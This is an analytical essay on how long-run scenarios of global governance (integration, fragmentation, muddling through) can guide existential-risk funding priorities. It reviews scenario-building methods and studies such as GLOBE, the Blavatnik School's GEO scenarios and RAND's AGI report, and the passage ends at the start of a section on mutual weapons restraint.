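# Using long-run scenarios of global governance to set priorities in existential-risk work

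## What governance scenarios are and why existential-risk work uses them

A global governance scenario describes how states and their shared institutions might deal with one another over the coming decades or centuries. Researchers and funders who want to lower the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse compare several scenarios, usually one in which states build stronger common institutions, one in which states split into rival blocs, and one in which governments patch up existing arrangements crisis by crisis. They then ask which projects would do good in each.

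Suppose a foundation can afford one large programme. It could fund treaty institutions, meaning the inspectors, secretariats and diplomatic channels through which governments agree limits on dangerous technologies. It could instead fund disaster preparation, such as food reserves for a war or pandemic, or technical safety research, which tries to make the technologies themselves less dangerous. The value of an inspectorate depends largely on whether the most powerful states will admit inspectors. Food reserves matter more if a large war is likelier. Safety research can help even when governments are hostile to each other, if engineers on each side adopt it, but they may not do so when their governments are racing to develop the technology.

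*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments will stay able to restrain advanced artificial intelligence (AI), argues that a prolonged conflict between the United States and China could rule out coordination on AI altogether. Even if leaders on both sides came to fear the technology, they would have to rebuild diplomatic channels during the conflict, while the hope of a military advantage pushed them to develop AI faster. In that scenario, much of the money spent on a treaty would be wasted.

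The foundation also has to look a long way ahead, since a treaty body may take decades to build and a later breakdown could undo its work.

### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The definition goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which distinguished such risks from disasters that are horrible but endurable. A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would fall outside the definition because humanity could recover. Extinction counts only if it comes early because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually anyway, if only from the heat death of the universe.

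Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later sorted existential risks into four classes: extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never fully develops its technology; flawed realization, in which it does so but in a way that is irreparably bad; and subsequent ruination, in which it does so in good shape but then loses everything. One of Bostrom's examples of stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, so a world order can be a source of existential risk as well as a defence against it.

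Bostrom's arithmetic explains why people who share this concern use it to set priorities. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least ten million billion lives of normal length could follow. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save an expected hundred million lives. The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when they occur, and some ethical theories reject both assumptions. For anyone who accepts them, close study is warranted for conditions that could shift many risks at once, as relations between powerful states plausibly do.

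Global governance means the institutions, rules and practices by which states and others manage common problems without a world government. It includes the UN Security Council and nuclear inspectors, as well as informal clubs such as the G-20, regional bodies and private organisations. A world government would be far stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines it as all humankind under one common political authority, and quotes the theorist Richard Falk's list of minimum requirements: third parties would settle all disputes by law, states would disarm completely, a global legislature could enforce its decisions, and there would be some central leadership. No existing institution combines these powers.

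Scholars of international relations describe the present condition as anarchy, meaning only that no authority stands above sovereign states. They disagree about what follows. Realists liken the international order to Hobbes's state of nature, in which each state does whatever its survival requires. Hedley Bull and other members of the "English school" argue that states without a common ruler still form a society with norms and rules. This dispute affects how much cooperation scenario writers can credibly include in a future without a world government.

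A great power is a state strong enough to shape the international system and resist coercion by other states. Scholars call a system unipolar if it has one great power, bipolar if it has two, and multipolar if it has more, usually at least four or five. According to the Munich Security Conference, scholars disagree about which term fits the world today, so even the starting point of a governance scenario is debatable.

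A scenario is an internally consistent description of one way the future could go, without a claim that it will. The IPCC (2007), the UN's panel on climate science, uses nearly the same definition and contrasts scenarios with forecasts. A forecast gives the probability of a defined event by a defined date, so people can score it afterwards. For example, "There is a 5 per cent chance that a permanent member of the Security Council will leave the United Nations before 2040" is a forecast. A story in which the great powers drift away from the UN while regional courts and trade systems take over its work is a scenario. Events can resemble the story more or less closely, but there is no set date on which it can be judged right or wrong.

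*Great Transition* (2002), an essay by Paul Raskin, Tariq Banuri and colleagues, gives three reasons why nobody can forecast the world's long-run future: knowledge of the system's present state is incomplete, small disturbances can send complex systems down different paths, and people have not yet made the choices on which the outcome depends. These are good reasons to be modest about prediction, but they do not show that scenarios improve anyone's judgement. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on scenario planning, acknowledges that the evidence is mixed on whether the method counters biases such as tunnel vision.

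### Where the approach comes from

The essay was the work of the Global Scenario Group, an international panel that Raskin convened in 1995 to study how the world might reach sustainable development. The group set out its framework in a founding paper, in which Gallopin, Hammond and colleagues (1997), in *Branch Points*, described scenarios as stories with a logical plot, told in words and numbers. They sorted long-run futures into three classes and gave each class two variants:

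- Conventional Worlds continue present patterns. In the Reference variant (later renamed Market Forces) competitive markets have to resolve social and environmental stress, and in Policy Reform governments act together to do it.
- Barbarization begins when problems overwhelm both markets and reform. Breakdown ends in unchecked conflict and the collapse of institutions. In Fortress World elites in protected enclaves control an impoverished majority outside.
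- Great Transitions depend on a change in values. Eco-communalism is a world of small, self-sufficient local democracies, and the New Sustainability Paradigm is a more equal global civilisation that stays urban and connected.

The group thought the world could fit several of these scenarios at once. In *Which Future Are We Living In?*, Raskin (2022) later described both 2002 and 2022 as mixtures of all six, in different proportions.

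Existential-risk work can use two features of this framework, though one needs changing. Gallopin and colleagues observed that high-level structures such as systems of governance usually change slowly while smaller parts change fast, and that a system can become so brittle that a fast local change tips the whole into a new state. This gives us reason to expect governance to persist for decades but to change abruptly when it does change. They also treated world wars, pandemics and "miracle" technologies as "sideswipes", surprises that strike a scenario from outside. Existential-risk scenarios need to include such events from the start, because the chance of a world war or an engineered pandemic should differ from one scenario to the next.

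*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code that had spread everywhere and enforced itself. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that every participant would rather not run. The concept therefore focuses long-run analysis on what a world order can do rather than on its legal form. Whether a singleton would be desirable is a separate, contested question.

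Later work widened the time horizon to its limit. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, studied the path of civilisation over the whole period in which it could exist. They distinguished four types:

- status quo trajectories, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is;
- catastrophe trajectories, in which one or more events do it significant harm;
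- technological transformation trajectories, in which radical breakthroughs put it on a different course;
- astronomical trajectories, in which it expands beyond Earth.

They judged the status quo unlikely to last into the distant future. Ordinary trends, compounded over centuries or millennia, probably produce a very different world, and slow astronomical processes would eventually end the status quo.

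Baum and colleagues then considered what people should do now if all welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, a view they used as an illustration but did not endorse. If extinction is a real threat and the only thing that could change the long-run path, preventing it comes first. If lesser catastrophes could also permanently end advanced civilisation, preventing those is a priority too. Speeding up beneficial technology makes sense if it can arrive before a catastrophe, and a similar condition applies to settling space. If nothing done today alters the long run, or nobody understands the effects well enough to act on them, improving welfare in the near term is a better use of money. They added that earlier writers had mostly favoured preventing extinction or permanent collapse without careful empirical study of the trajectories, which made it hard to say who was right.

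Governance scenarios apply the same conditional reasoning to how states behave along the way, which the four trajectory types leave open. A few researchers have begun to combine these scenarios with trajectories. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates ten long-run civilisations that differ in governance, resources and technology, and gives each a rate of existential hazard. The modellers derived those rates from the scenario narratives by what they call structured reasoning, not from data, so readers can use the numbers to see what the assumptions imply but not to test them.

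### Four futures for global governance

The clearest set of scenarios about governance itself is in *Global Governance 2025*, a 2010 joint study by the US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments for the American government, and the EU Institute for Security Studies, a foreign-policy research institute in Paris. The study drew on consultations with officials, academics and business people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Africa and the Gulf. It concluded that the existing patchwork of institutions would probably fall behind the problems it faced unless states reformed it extensively, and it presented four scenarios for the following fifteen years.

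In "Barely keeping afloat", governments meet each crisis with temporary arrangements. Formal institutions stay largely unreformed, Western states carry a disproportionate share of the work, and no single crisis is large enough to overwhelm the system. The drafters illustrated this scenario with an invented blog covering 2012 to 2020. In it, a bargain with Iran succeeds, a naval clash between China and Vietnam then wrecks Security Council reform, and a contributor finally concedes that "our resilience has been more a matter of luck". The drafters called this future unsustainable in the long term because it depends on no overwhelming crisis ever occurring.

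In "Fragmentation", the stronger countries and regions seek safety by shutting out dangers from abroad. Asian governments form a regional order that can support itself economically, Europe turns inward over falling living standards, and globalisation slows but does not stop. In an imaginary newspaper column from 2023, the writer mourns the G-20 and the G-7 and reports that governments have put major carbon cuts on hold. The writer also worries about nuclear arms races in the Middle East and South Asia, but does not think the world is back in the 1930s.

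The "Concert of Europe redux" scenario is named after the nineteenth-century practice in which Europe's great powers consulted one another to contain crises. In the scenario, a severe threat, perhaps a looming environmental disaster or a war that might spread, frightens governments into reform. The United States shares more power, China and India carry more of the burden, and the European Union takes on a larger role. In a slower version, the concert forms over a long period as incomes converge.

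The last scenario, "Conflict trumps cooperation", begins with frustrated middle classes feeding nationalism in emerging powers, above all China. Tension grows between China and the United States, and among the emerging powers as they compete for resources and client states. Reform of global institutions becomes impossible, and regional cooperation suffers too.

The study also gave rough likelihoods for the four scenarios, in words rather than numbers. It was not meant as an analysis of existential risk. It looked fifteen years ahead and deliberately left out nuclear proliferation and cybersecurity because others were already covering them. Its value for longer-range work is in the patterns of behaviour it describes, which researchers can extend over a century, though with much less confidence.

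### Three families and what they omit

Most comparisons reduce futures like these to three families. In integration, shared institutions come to settle disputes and bind the great powers. In fragmentation, states or blocs separate, compete and stop sharing rules. In muddling through, institutions stay largely unreformed and governments deal with crises one at a time. (Raskin and colleagues used "Muddling Through" differently, for the outlook of people who decline to think about the global future.) The UN's *Global Risk Report 2024* orders its four scenarios similarly, by how much joint action states take.

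| Family | *Global Governance 2025* | Nearest Global Scenario Group variant | UN scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Concert of Europe redux | Policy Reform | Progress; Breakthrough |
| Fragmentation | Fragmentation; Conflict trumps cooperation | Fortress World | Breakdown |
| Muddling through | Barely keeping afloat | Market Forces | Status Quo |

The scheme fits only loosely. Fortress World, for instance, is divided more between rich and poor than between blocs. People still use the scheme because it is easy to remember and explain. Gallopin and colleagues faced the same trade-off between richness and brevity. *Scenario Archetypes*, a review that compared their variants with other scenario sets, found that the sets converged on a few themes.

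The most serious loss is that the fragmentation family does not distinguish separation from war. It includes both blocs that trade little and ignore each other, which may be fairly safe, and blocs that fight over clients and resources, which may not be. CIGI, a Canadian institute that studies international governance, lists a bloc-based system and outright disorder separately among its five scenarios. The integration family is just as broad. A concert of great powers that any member can leave has little in common with a world state, and even less with one that a single country has imposed by force.

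Some futures don't fit in the table. One is general collapse, after which there may be no states left to integrate or divide. Others depend on something other than the great powers, such as Bostrom's machine singleton, a worldwide change in values, or the middle-power strategy that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed in his 2026 Davos speech. In *What Comes Next for Global Order After Mark Carney's Speech?*, Samson took the speech as a sign that a broad range of orders was still plausible.

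The real world need not fit the same family of scenarios on every subject, or stay in one over time. States could integrate on pandemics while splitting on AI. They could also muddle through until a crisis pushes them into a different scenario. *Global Governance 2025* similarly expected that manageable crises might spur reform, while long inaction would raise the risk of complete breakdown.

### The order of the work

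An analyst who wants to use governance scenarios to choose between projects first builds a small set of them, deciding which trends to hold fixed and which to vary. The analyst then states who would have to agree to what in each scenario, and what would keep the arrangement in place. This step comes before any discussion of danger because money should not go toward a future that there is no way to reach, even if it is attractive.

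The analyst then assesses the existential risk in each scenario, hazard by hazard where possible, since a global order that makes nuclear war less likely might make permanent tyranny more likely. The next step is to decide whether to weight the scenarios by probability, by importance or not at all. The foundation can then compare treaty institutions, food reserves and safety research by how much each would reduce risk in each scenario. Finally, the analyst checks the scenarios against events, using signs chosen in advance, and revises the set when developments don't fit any of them.

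## Building a set of scenarios

Most teams that build scenarios follow a similar procedure. They choose the decision the scenarios should inform and the year the scenarios end. They list the forces that could shape the world by then, and separate those they will take as given from those that could turn out differently. For each uncertain force, they describe a few possible outcomes. They then combine the outcomes of different forces, discard contradictory combinations, and write up a handful of the rest. Every step calls for judgement, and someone comparing existential risks will sometimes have to judge differently from the business and government planners who usually build scenarios.

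A well-documented example comes from GLOBE, an EU-funded research project on what stands in the way of effective cooperation on trade, finance, security and climate change. *The future(s) of global governance* (Saz-Carranza, Rueda-Sabater et al., 2024) explains how the team built four scenarios of the world in 2035 and a matching scenario of global governance for each. The paper places this work in the "intuitive logics" school, which relies more on qualitative judgement and discussion with experts than on computer models. The school grew out of techniques that Herman Kahn developed in the 1960s and Royal Dutch Shell adopted late in that decade. One of Shell's scenarios included an oil crisis much like the one of 1973.

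### The decision and the end date

The decision determines which forces belong on the list. *The Four GEO Scenarios* (2026), from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes futures for the global economic order to test strategies against. Its thirteen variables include the growth rate of the British economy. That variable is useful to a British official, but the foundation choosing between treaty institutions, food reserves and safety research could replace it with factors such as the great powers' willingness to admit inspectors.

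When the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built scenarios for advanced AI, it kept a factor only if a change in it would alter a major decision, such as where to invest billions or what to include in an international agreement. Twenty-five factors met this test. One was the outcome of the 2024 US presidential election, which voters decided while the project was still running, so a list of open questions can go out of date before the scenarios are finished.

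Teams usually choose an end date based on how far ahead they feel able to see. The GLOBE team first wrote its scenarios for 2030 and later moved them to 2035, while the Blavatnik School's scenarios end in 2040. The foundation would do better to base its end date on how long the effects of its spending will last, which could be most of a century for a treaty body.

### Premises and uncertainties

A premise is a trend that a team assumes in every scenario, while an uncertainty is a factor that it varies between scenarios. Saz-Carranza and colleagues chose demographics, digitalisation and climate change as their three premises. Demographics is a clear choice because 90 per cent of the people who will be alive in 2035 have already been born.

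Even a solid premise has uncertain parts. The ages of national populations in 2035 are nearly fixed, but migration could still vary. The GLOBE team split the single climate entry on their starting list into a premise, rising temperatures, and an uncertainty, what governments do about them. They also added the expansion of government, dropped cultural affinities, and merged trade policy and data flows into a broader factor for economic structure. They ended with a dozen uncertainties in four groups, covering international relations, national politics and economics, companies and technology, and society. They call the number a compromise, because fewer would have oversimplified the world and more would have been hard to manage.

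What counts as a premise depends on the scenarios' purpose. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible and will transform the world. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The Centre for Future Generations left open whether AI will be able to speed up AI research at least threefold.

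Uncertainties should also be reasonably independent. If two factors always move together, listing both adds combinations but no new futures. The Centre's team therefore cut its twenty-five factors to nine, removing those that mainly act through another factor on the list and those that mainly result from one. For instance, it removed job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

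### Combining the answers

The GLOBE team treated each of the twelve uncertainties as a continuous range between two opposite end points, so the number of possible worlds is infinite. Even if each uncertainty could only sit at one end or the other, there would be 2¹², or 4,096, combinations.

There are too many stories to read all 4,096, so teams test pairs of answers instead. With *n* factors that have *k* possible answers each, there are *k*ⁿ combinations but only *k*² × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For twelve factors with two answers each, that is 264 pairs. If the two answers in a pair cannot both hold, teams can discard every combination that contains both. Researchers call this test a cross-consistency assessment, and they call the whole method, from laying out the factors to removing the contradictions, morphological analysis. Testing pairs misses contradictions that arise only when three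 or more answers are combined. For example, a government may be able to afford any two of three large programmes but not all three.

Saz-Carranza and colleagues worked less formally. They combined the international uncertainties first, then added the other groups one at a time, discarding worlds in which two end points clashed, such as a split between the superpowers and fluid relations among governments.

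This test is reasonable for relations in general, but applying it to every subject would do harm. The United States and the Soviet Union were deeply divided when both signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Even in the GLOBE team's most divided scenario, the treaty and the international nuclear inspectorate survive, and China and the United States find common ground on regulating large technology companies. Futures in which hostile powers still agree on one danger may be the most useful to study for existential-risk work, so analysts should apply the test to each hazard separately.

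The team judged the remaining worlds by five criteria from the scenario literature. A scenario should be plausible, meaning that it could conceivably happen. It should also be more than a small variation on the others, be internally consistent, help someone make a decision, and challenge conventional thinking. The team says that rational analysis can rule out impossible worlds, but that choosing among the possible ones is a creative task.

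The result was also less open than this suggests. The project's funder had supplied in advance one word for each governance scenario it expected: regressive, disjointed, incremental and transformational. The team discloses this and says it kept the words in mind. Because the words mostly describe how far global governance will retreat or advance, the finished set was likely to range from worse cooperation to better. They leave no obvious place for a world in which governments cooperate closely and thereby create a new danger, such as Bostrom's stable regime that blocks technological change. An analyst who starts with integration, fragmentation and muddling through as headings, and then looks for a story to fit each, risks narrowing the set in the same way. It is safer to work out the combinations first, then use the family names as labels.

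### How other teams have done it

The simplest design is a grid. Pavel and colleagues crossed two possibilities for AGI development (a single actor leads, or several race closely) with four outcomes for world power: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops. They wrote a scenario for each of the eight combinations and revised the scenarios after interviews with 26 specialists.

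The grid can be taken in at a glance and leaves out no future. But the paper notes that its two factors are not fully independent, since political decisions can concentrate or spread the technology. The second factor is also a result, whereas most designs use causes, and this makes risk hard to compare across cells. For example, war defines one scenario, in which it halts development by a single leader, but people also widely fear war in another scenario, a new cold war between the United States and China. The grid does not show how much of the danger of war belongs to each.

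The Centre for Future Generations turned each of its nine factors into a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 (2⁹) combinations of answers. Its team then examined pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. With yes-or-no questions, removing one pair of answers eliminates a quarter of all combinations, here 128, so each exclusion needs a good reason.

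The team excluded, for example, the pairing of an escalating AI rivalry between the United States and China with a lack of AI that can automate AI research. It argued that governments would not treat AI as such a high security priority without the rapid gains that automation would bring. This may be wrong. A government can race towards a technology because it expects the gains, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

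The Centre's team grouped what was left into about ten storylines and revised them further as twenty outside experts commented. The team had assumed, for example, that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. Some reviewers thought a long, tense stand-off was also possible, and the team kept both endings because they had different implications for policy. Analysts who use a single fragmentation scenario for both separate blocs and warring ones could split it in the same way. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the final five scenarios.

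A larger design can produce numbers that make it look more rigorous than it is. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) described the future of AI with 14 factors. Four of these had four possible conditions and ten had three, giving 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544, combinations. The study ended with four scenarios, but nobody examined all the combinations to find them.

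The researchers asked specialists to rate the impact and likelihood of each condition separately, and received 42 completed surveys on impact and 79 on likelihood. They averaged the ratings for each pair of conditions and removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, which left 1,120. A clustering algorithm then grouped pairs with similar scores. The user of such an algorithm chooses the number of groups.

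Two conditions can have similar scores without being likely to occur together. In one of the four scenarios, rival blocs compete for dominance in AI, yet safety standards and governance are fairly good. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that some of this scenario's features are less intuitive. A surprising combination can be valuable, but somebody has to explain how it could come about.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* used a stricter version of the pair test to build its ten scenarios of civilisation a thousand years from now. The researchers first described society with three factors: the economy (scarcity or abundance), political power (held by one, a few, all or none) and social structure (hierarchical or distributed). These give 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations, and 20 pairs of values from different factors. A language model drafted arguments for and against each pair. The researchers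 corrected the arguments, scored each pair from 0 to 3 for consistency, and rejected the eight that scored below 2, such as one-person rule with a distributed society.

Only three combinations survived:

- one ruler over a hierarchical society with scarce resources;
- a few rulers over the same kind of society, which the researchers consider closest to the present;
- abundance in a distributed society where everyone shares power.

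They then crossed these with the 11 combinations of technology factors left from an original 360. After checking which pairs matched and merging similar ones, they had ten scenarios.

Two of the discarded futures matter a great deal for existential risk. One is "rule by none", which included a breakdown of world politics, and the other is a single ruler in a world of abundance. A dictatorship with ample resources and no rivals is logically possible, and it is a standard example of how humanity could survive but permanently lose its potential. For the technology factors, the researchers were stricter still and dropped any pair that scored below the maximum, which made the test for contradictions a test for likelihood as well.

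| Study | Period | Factors | Possible combinations | Scenarios kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saz-Carranza and colleagues | To 2035 | 12, each a continuum | 4,096 from end points alone | 4 |
| Blavatnik School of Government | To 2040 | 13, with two or three values | 472,392 | 4 |
| Pavel and colleagues | No fixed date | 2, with two and four values | 8 | 8 |
| Özcan and colleagues | To the early 2030s | 9 yes-or-no questions | 512 | 5 |
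| Kilian and colleagues | From under 20 to over 40 years | 14, with three or four values | 15,116,544 | 4 |
| *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* | 1,000 years | 8, with two to five values | 5,760 | 10 |

### The events that teams leave out

For existential-risk work, the most important fault of ordinary foresight is that it excludes extreme events. The Blavatnik School of Government team lists seven "tail risks", very unlikely events that would do great damage: a global conflict, a lethal global pandemic, a major ecosystem collapse, severe disruption of satellites, the break-up of the European Union, China fully replacing the United States as the dominant power, and an American decision to close dollar markets. The team left all seven out of its main scenarios, largely because it did not find them plausible. It also holds fifteen trends fixed in every scenario, including "There is no World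 War Three".

Excluding these events is defensible for a project about the economic order over fifteen years, because advice on tariffs or reserve currencies would be of little use after a nuclear war. But someone trying to prevent extinction or collapse is concerned almost entirely with the first three events on the list. If every scenario assumes there will be no world war, comparing the scenarios cannot show which kind of order would make such a war more likely.

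Leaving out an unlikely future can also mean leaving out most of the risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a descent into open hostility between the great powers has a 5 per cent chance and would carry a 20 per cent risk of extinction, while all other futures together have a 95 per cent chance and carry a 0.5 per cent risk. The hostile future then contributes one percentage point to the total risk, and the others contribute slightly less than half a point. A team that dropped the hostile future as too unlikely would leave out about two-thirds of the total risk.

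Part of the trouble is that "plausible" has two meanings. In the GLOBE team's criteria, it covers anything that could conceivably happen, which would include a world war. In practice, people often use it for what seems likely enough to plan for, and their sense of that depends heavily on what they are used to. Pavel and colleagues quote the strategist Thomas Schelling's 1962 warning, from a foreword to a book on Pearl Harbor, that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

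Studies with much longer horizons have the same gap. The technosphere researchers assumed in all ten scenarios that humans had not died out, and they excluded civilisations at a turning point. This made sense because they wanted to know what signs a living civilisation would give to a distant observer, but anyone who borrows their scenarios has to add the risk of extinction separately.

### Putting extreme events back

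Adding "Is there a world war?" to the list of uncertainties is a poor fix. Each new yes-or-no question doubles the number of combinations, so five hazards would multiply it by 32. Adding hazards also makes the comparison circular. If the analyst defines fragmentation as the future that contains a world war, fragmentation will come out as the most dangerous scenario regardless of the evidence about rival blocs.

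A better fix is to define the scenarios by how states govern their common affairs, remove any premise that rules out a catastrophe, and treat each hazard as possible in every scenario. The analyst can then ask how likely each hazard is under each arrangement and how well governments would contain it.

The Blavatnik School's design offers a model for answering the second question. After excluding its tail risks, the team ran four milder shocks through every scenario: a cryptocurrency crash, a pandemic that disrupts supply chains, an extreme heatwave, and unrest that closes the Panama Canal. The responses differ by scenario. When the great powers manage their rivalry, the United States and China set up a joint pandemic taskforce. When they are openly at odds, Washington presses its allies to buy American, the International Monetary Fund cannot agree on rescues, and China lends directly to the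 affected countries. An existential-risk analyst could run the same exercise with much worse shocks, replacing the supply-chain pandemic with an engineered one that kills a large share of those it infects.

Some disasters would also change the scenario. A nuclear war that left survivors might destroy the institutions that defined the earlier world, so the set needs at least one future that begins after a partial collapse. Without such a future, the analyst cannot tell whether recovery is likely, and a project that helps survivors rebuild will look worthless.

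The analyst should also record why each combination was excluded. A real contradiction is a good reason whatever the stakes, but unlikelihood is a weak one when the consequences would be grave. Irrelevance can be a good reason, but excluding scenarios on that basis can mislead readers. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. Its team did this because it considered misuse more important for policymakers, not because it thought such futures unlikely. A reader who did not know this might conclude from the set that open models nearly always lead to disaster.

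Two of the AI studies deliberately kept extreme futures. Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for their impact and included unlikely events, reasoning that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify a government response. Kilian and colleagues had impact and likelihood rated separately. One of their four scenarios is a sudden leap in AI capability during an arms race, which they assess as the least likely and most consequential of the four.

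Selecting scenarios for impact has its own bias, because participants list the extremes they already worry about. Pavel and colleagues caution that they interviewed mainly AI experts and that their scenarios may share those experts' blind spots. Such a panel might not mention a volcanic eruption that ruins harvests worldwide, though that risk is one of the best reasons to fund food reserves.

The foundation could build a repaired set by hand from the answers to three questions. Relations between the great powers could be cooperative, wary or hostile. Shared institutions could bind the great powers, work only where those powers agree, or have lapsed. Either a few actors or many could control the most dangerous technologies. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The only outright contradiction is between hostile relations and binding institutions, since powers that let institutions settle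 their disputes are not hostile in the relevant sense. Removing the two combinations that contain this pair leaves 16.

Logic will not reduce the list much further, so the foundation has to choose. Five combinations of the first two answers would cover its decision:

- cooperative powers and binding institutions, which is integration;
- wary powers and institutions that work where the powers agree, which is muddling through;
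- wary powers and lapsed institutions, a fragmented world of separate blocs;
- hostile powers and lapsed institutions, a fragmented world close to war;
- hostile powers that still have working institutions for one or two shared dangers.

The last scenario belongs on the list because money for treaty institutions might achieve something there, a possibility that a simpler set would leave out. The foundation can test each of the five scenarios with dangerous technology held by few actors and by many, apply the same severe shocks to all of them, and add a future that begins after a collapse. The definitions don't include war, so its likelihood in each scenario remains a question to investigate.

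### From fifteen years to several centuries

A longer horizon weakens the premises first. Most of the people who will be alive in 2035 have already been born, but hardly any of those who will be alive in 2135 have, so demographics can no longer be treated as fixed. The Blavatnik School of Government team could take rising temperatures as given because climate policy adopted now would change them only after the fifteen years its scenarios covered. Over a century, that policy is one of the main things that could differ between scenarios. The team's assumptions that China will not replace the United States and that the European Union will stay united would also need a new defence, or would have to be treated as uncertainties.

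Extreme events also become harder to exclude over longer periods. If the chance of a global war were a constant 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one would be about 7 per cent over fifteen years, 39 per cent over a century and 78 per cent over three centuries. A planner might reasonably leave such a war out of a fifteen-year scenario, but a three-century scenario without one would be an exception.

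Scenarios that reach further ahead need more general factors. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* notes that existing methods look years or decades ahead and that no general method exists for centuries or millennia. It uses values such as "rule by few" because today's states and ideologies may mean nothing in a thousand years. It also acknowledges that another team following the same steps might describe quite different worlds. General terms stay applicable for longer but help less with a decision. The foundation could know that a few actors will hold power in the year 3000 and still not know whether any of them will allow inspections.

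Finally, a world can pass through several scenarios if it has enough time. If each 25-year period could bring integration, fragmentation or muddling through, there would be 3⁴, or 81, possible paths through one century and 3¹², or 531,441, through three. One of the ten technosphere scenarios swings repeatedly between growth and collapse, and no single label would describe its governance well.

A workable compromise is to build two linked sets of scenarios. The near set covers perhaps twenty years and describes actual states and institutions in enough detail to inform a funding decision. The far set contains a few general conditions that could last for centuries, such as binding world institutions, a permanent division into blocs, rule by a single power, or a civilisation that never recovers from collapse. The analyst then asks which near futures leave each far condition possible and which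 rule it out. The Centre for Future Generations did something similar over a shorter period, giving several of its scenarios the same opening years before they diverge at a decisive event. The events that matter most to the foundation are those after which a good long-run condition could no longer be reached, because money spent before such an event may achieve things that no amount could achieve later.

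## Integration: what it requires and how it would change the risk

The integration family contains at least four forms of world order, which states would reach by different routes and which could fail in different ways. The essay *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) found that some scholars who came back to the idea had a formal world state in mind and others a much looser system.

The loosest form of integration is a dense union of states. Members keep their own governments and armies but are so closely bound by trade, common rules and courts that war between them becomes almost impossible, as in the European Union. The "flowing" world, one of the GLOBE project's scenarios for 2035, is a near-term version of integration. Because it ends so soon, it can describe growing cooperation, but it cannot show whether great powers would obey a binding ruling over something they badly wanted.

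A second form regulates weapons and leaves most other matters alone. The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes a union of this kind, in which no member may hold nuclear weapons ready for use and no central body holds them either.

A world state goes further. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) defines it as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It could still leave culture, economic policy and local politics to its members, and even let them keep national armies, if a common authority could command a response to threats. Wendt thinks a completed European Union extended to the whole globe would qualify.

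Bess (2022), in *Global Government in a World of Democracies and Dictatorships*, sketches a federal version for the year 2150. A world constitution sets the rules, a world court settles disputes, and weighted voting replaces the veto in the Security Council. New UN offices deal with emerging technologies and climate change. Bess presents this as the result of a century of small reforms, which governments accept because crises keep getting worse. Replacing the veto would be difficult because all five permanent members of the Security Council must ratify any change to the UN Charter, so any one of them could block it.

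The last form is a singleton that one country, group or machine imposes on everyone else.

| Form | Who controls the most destructive weapons | Can a member leave? | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense union of states | The member states | Usually | Trade, shared institutions and democracy |
| Union to restrain weapons | Nobody holds them ready for use | Yes | Successive arms control treaties |
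| World state | A common authority | No | The struggle for recognition, or reform after crises |
| Imposed singleton | The victor | No | Conquest or a decisive lead in technology |

### Trade, institutions and democracy

Liberal theorists of international relations, who explain state behavior largely by domestic and international institutions, offer a peaceful route to a dense union. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), a working paper from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, combines three theories to describe this route.

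The first route to integration is trade. Governments begin by cutting tariffs, then harmonise their regulations, and then need a way to settle disputes over them. War becomes more expensive because it would cut each side off from its suppliers and customers. France and Germany followed this logic after 1945 when they pooled their coal and steel, the materials they would have needed to fight each other.

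The second theory comes from Robert Keohane's book *After Hegemony*. International institutions make treaties easier to negotiate and help governments find out what others are doing. They are harder to set up than to maintain, so governments have reason to keep them even after the dominant power that founded them declines. States comply partly to protect their reputations, partly because they come to accept the ideas behind the rules, and partly because the rules become part of national law.

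According to the third theory, the democratic peace, liberal democracies rarely fight one another. Francis Fukuyama and others add that modernisation favours democracy over its rivals. If every state became democratic, governments would have less to fear and could disarm. Jebari and Adler expect the three processes to reinforce each other, since trade brings prosperity, prosperity encourages democracy, and democracies trust each other enough to build more institutions.

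This route requires great powers to keep trading even when they fear depending on a rival, and the largest autocracies to become democracies. As Wendt points out, liberal theories predict progress only if institutions, interdependence and democracy last, and nothing guarantees that they will. Western Europe integrated under American military protection and with a common enemy to the east. The world as a whole has neither, so the European example is less encouraging than it looks.

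### Mutual restraint of weapons

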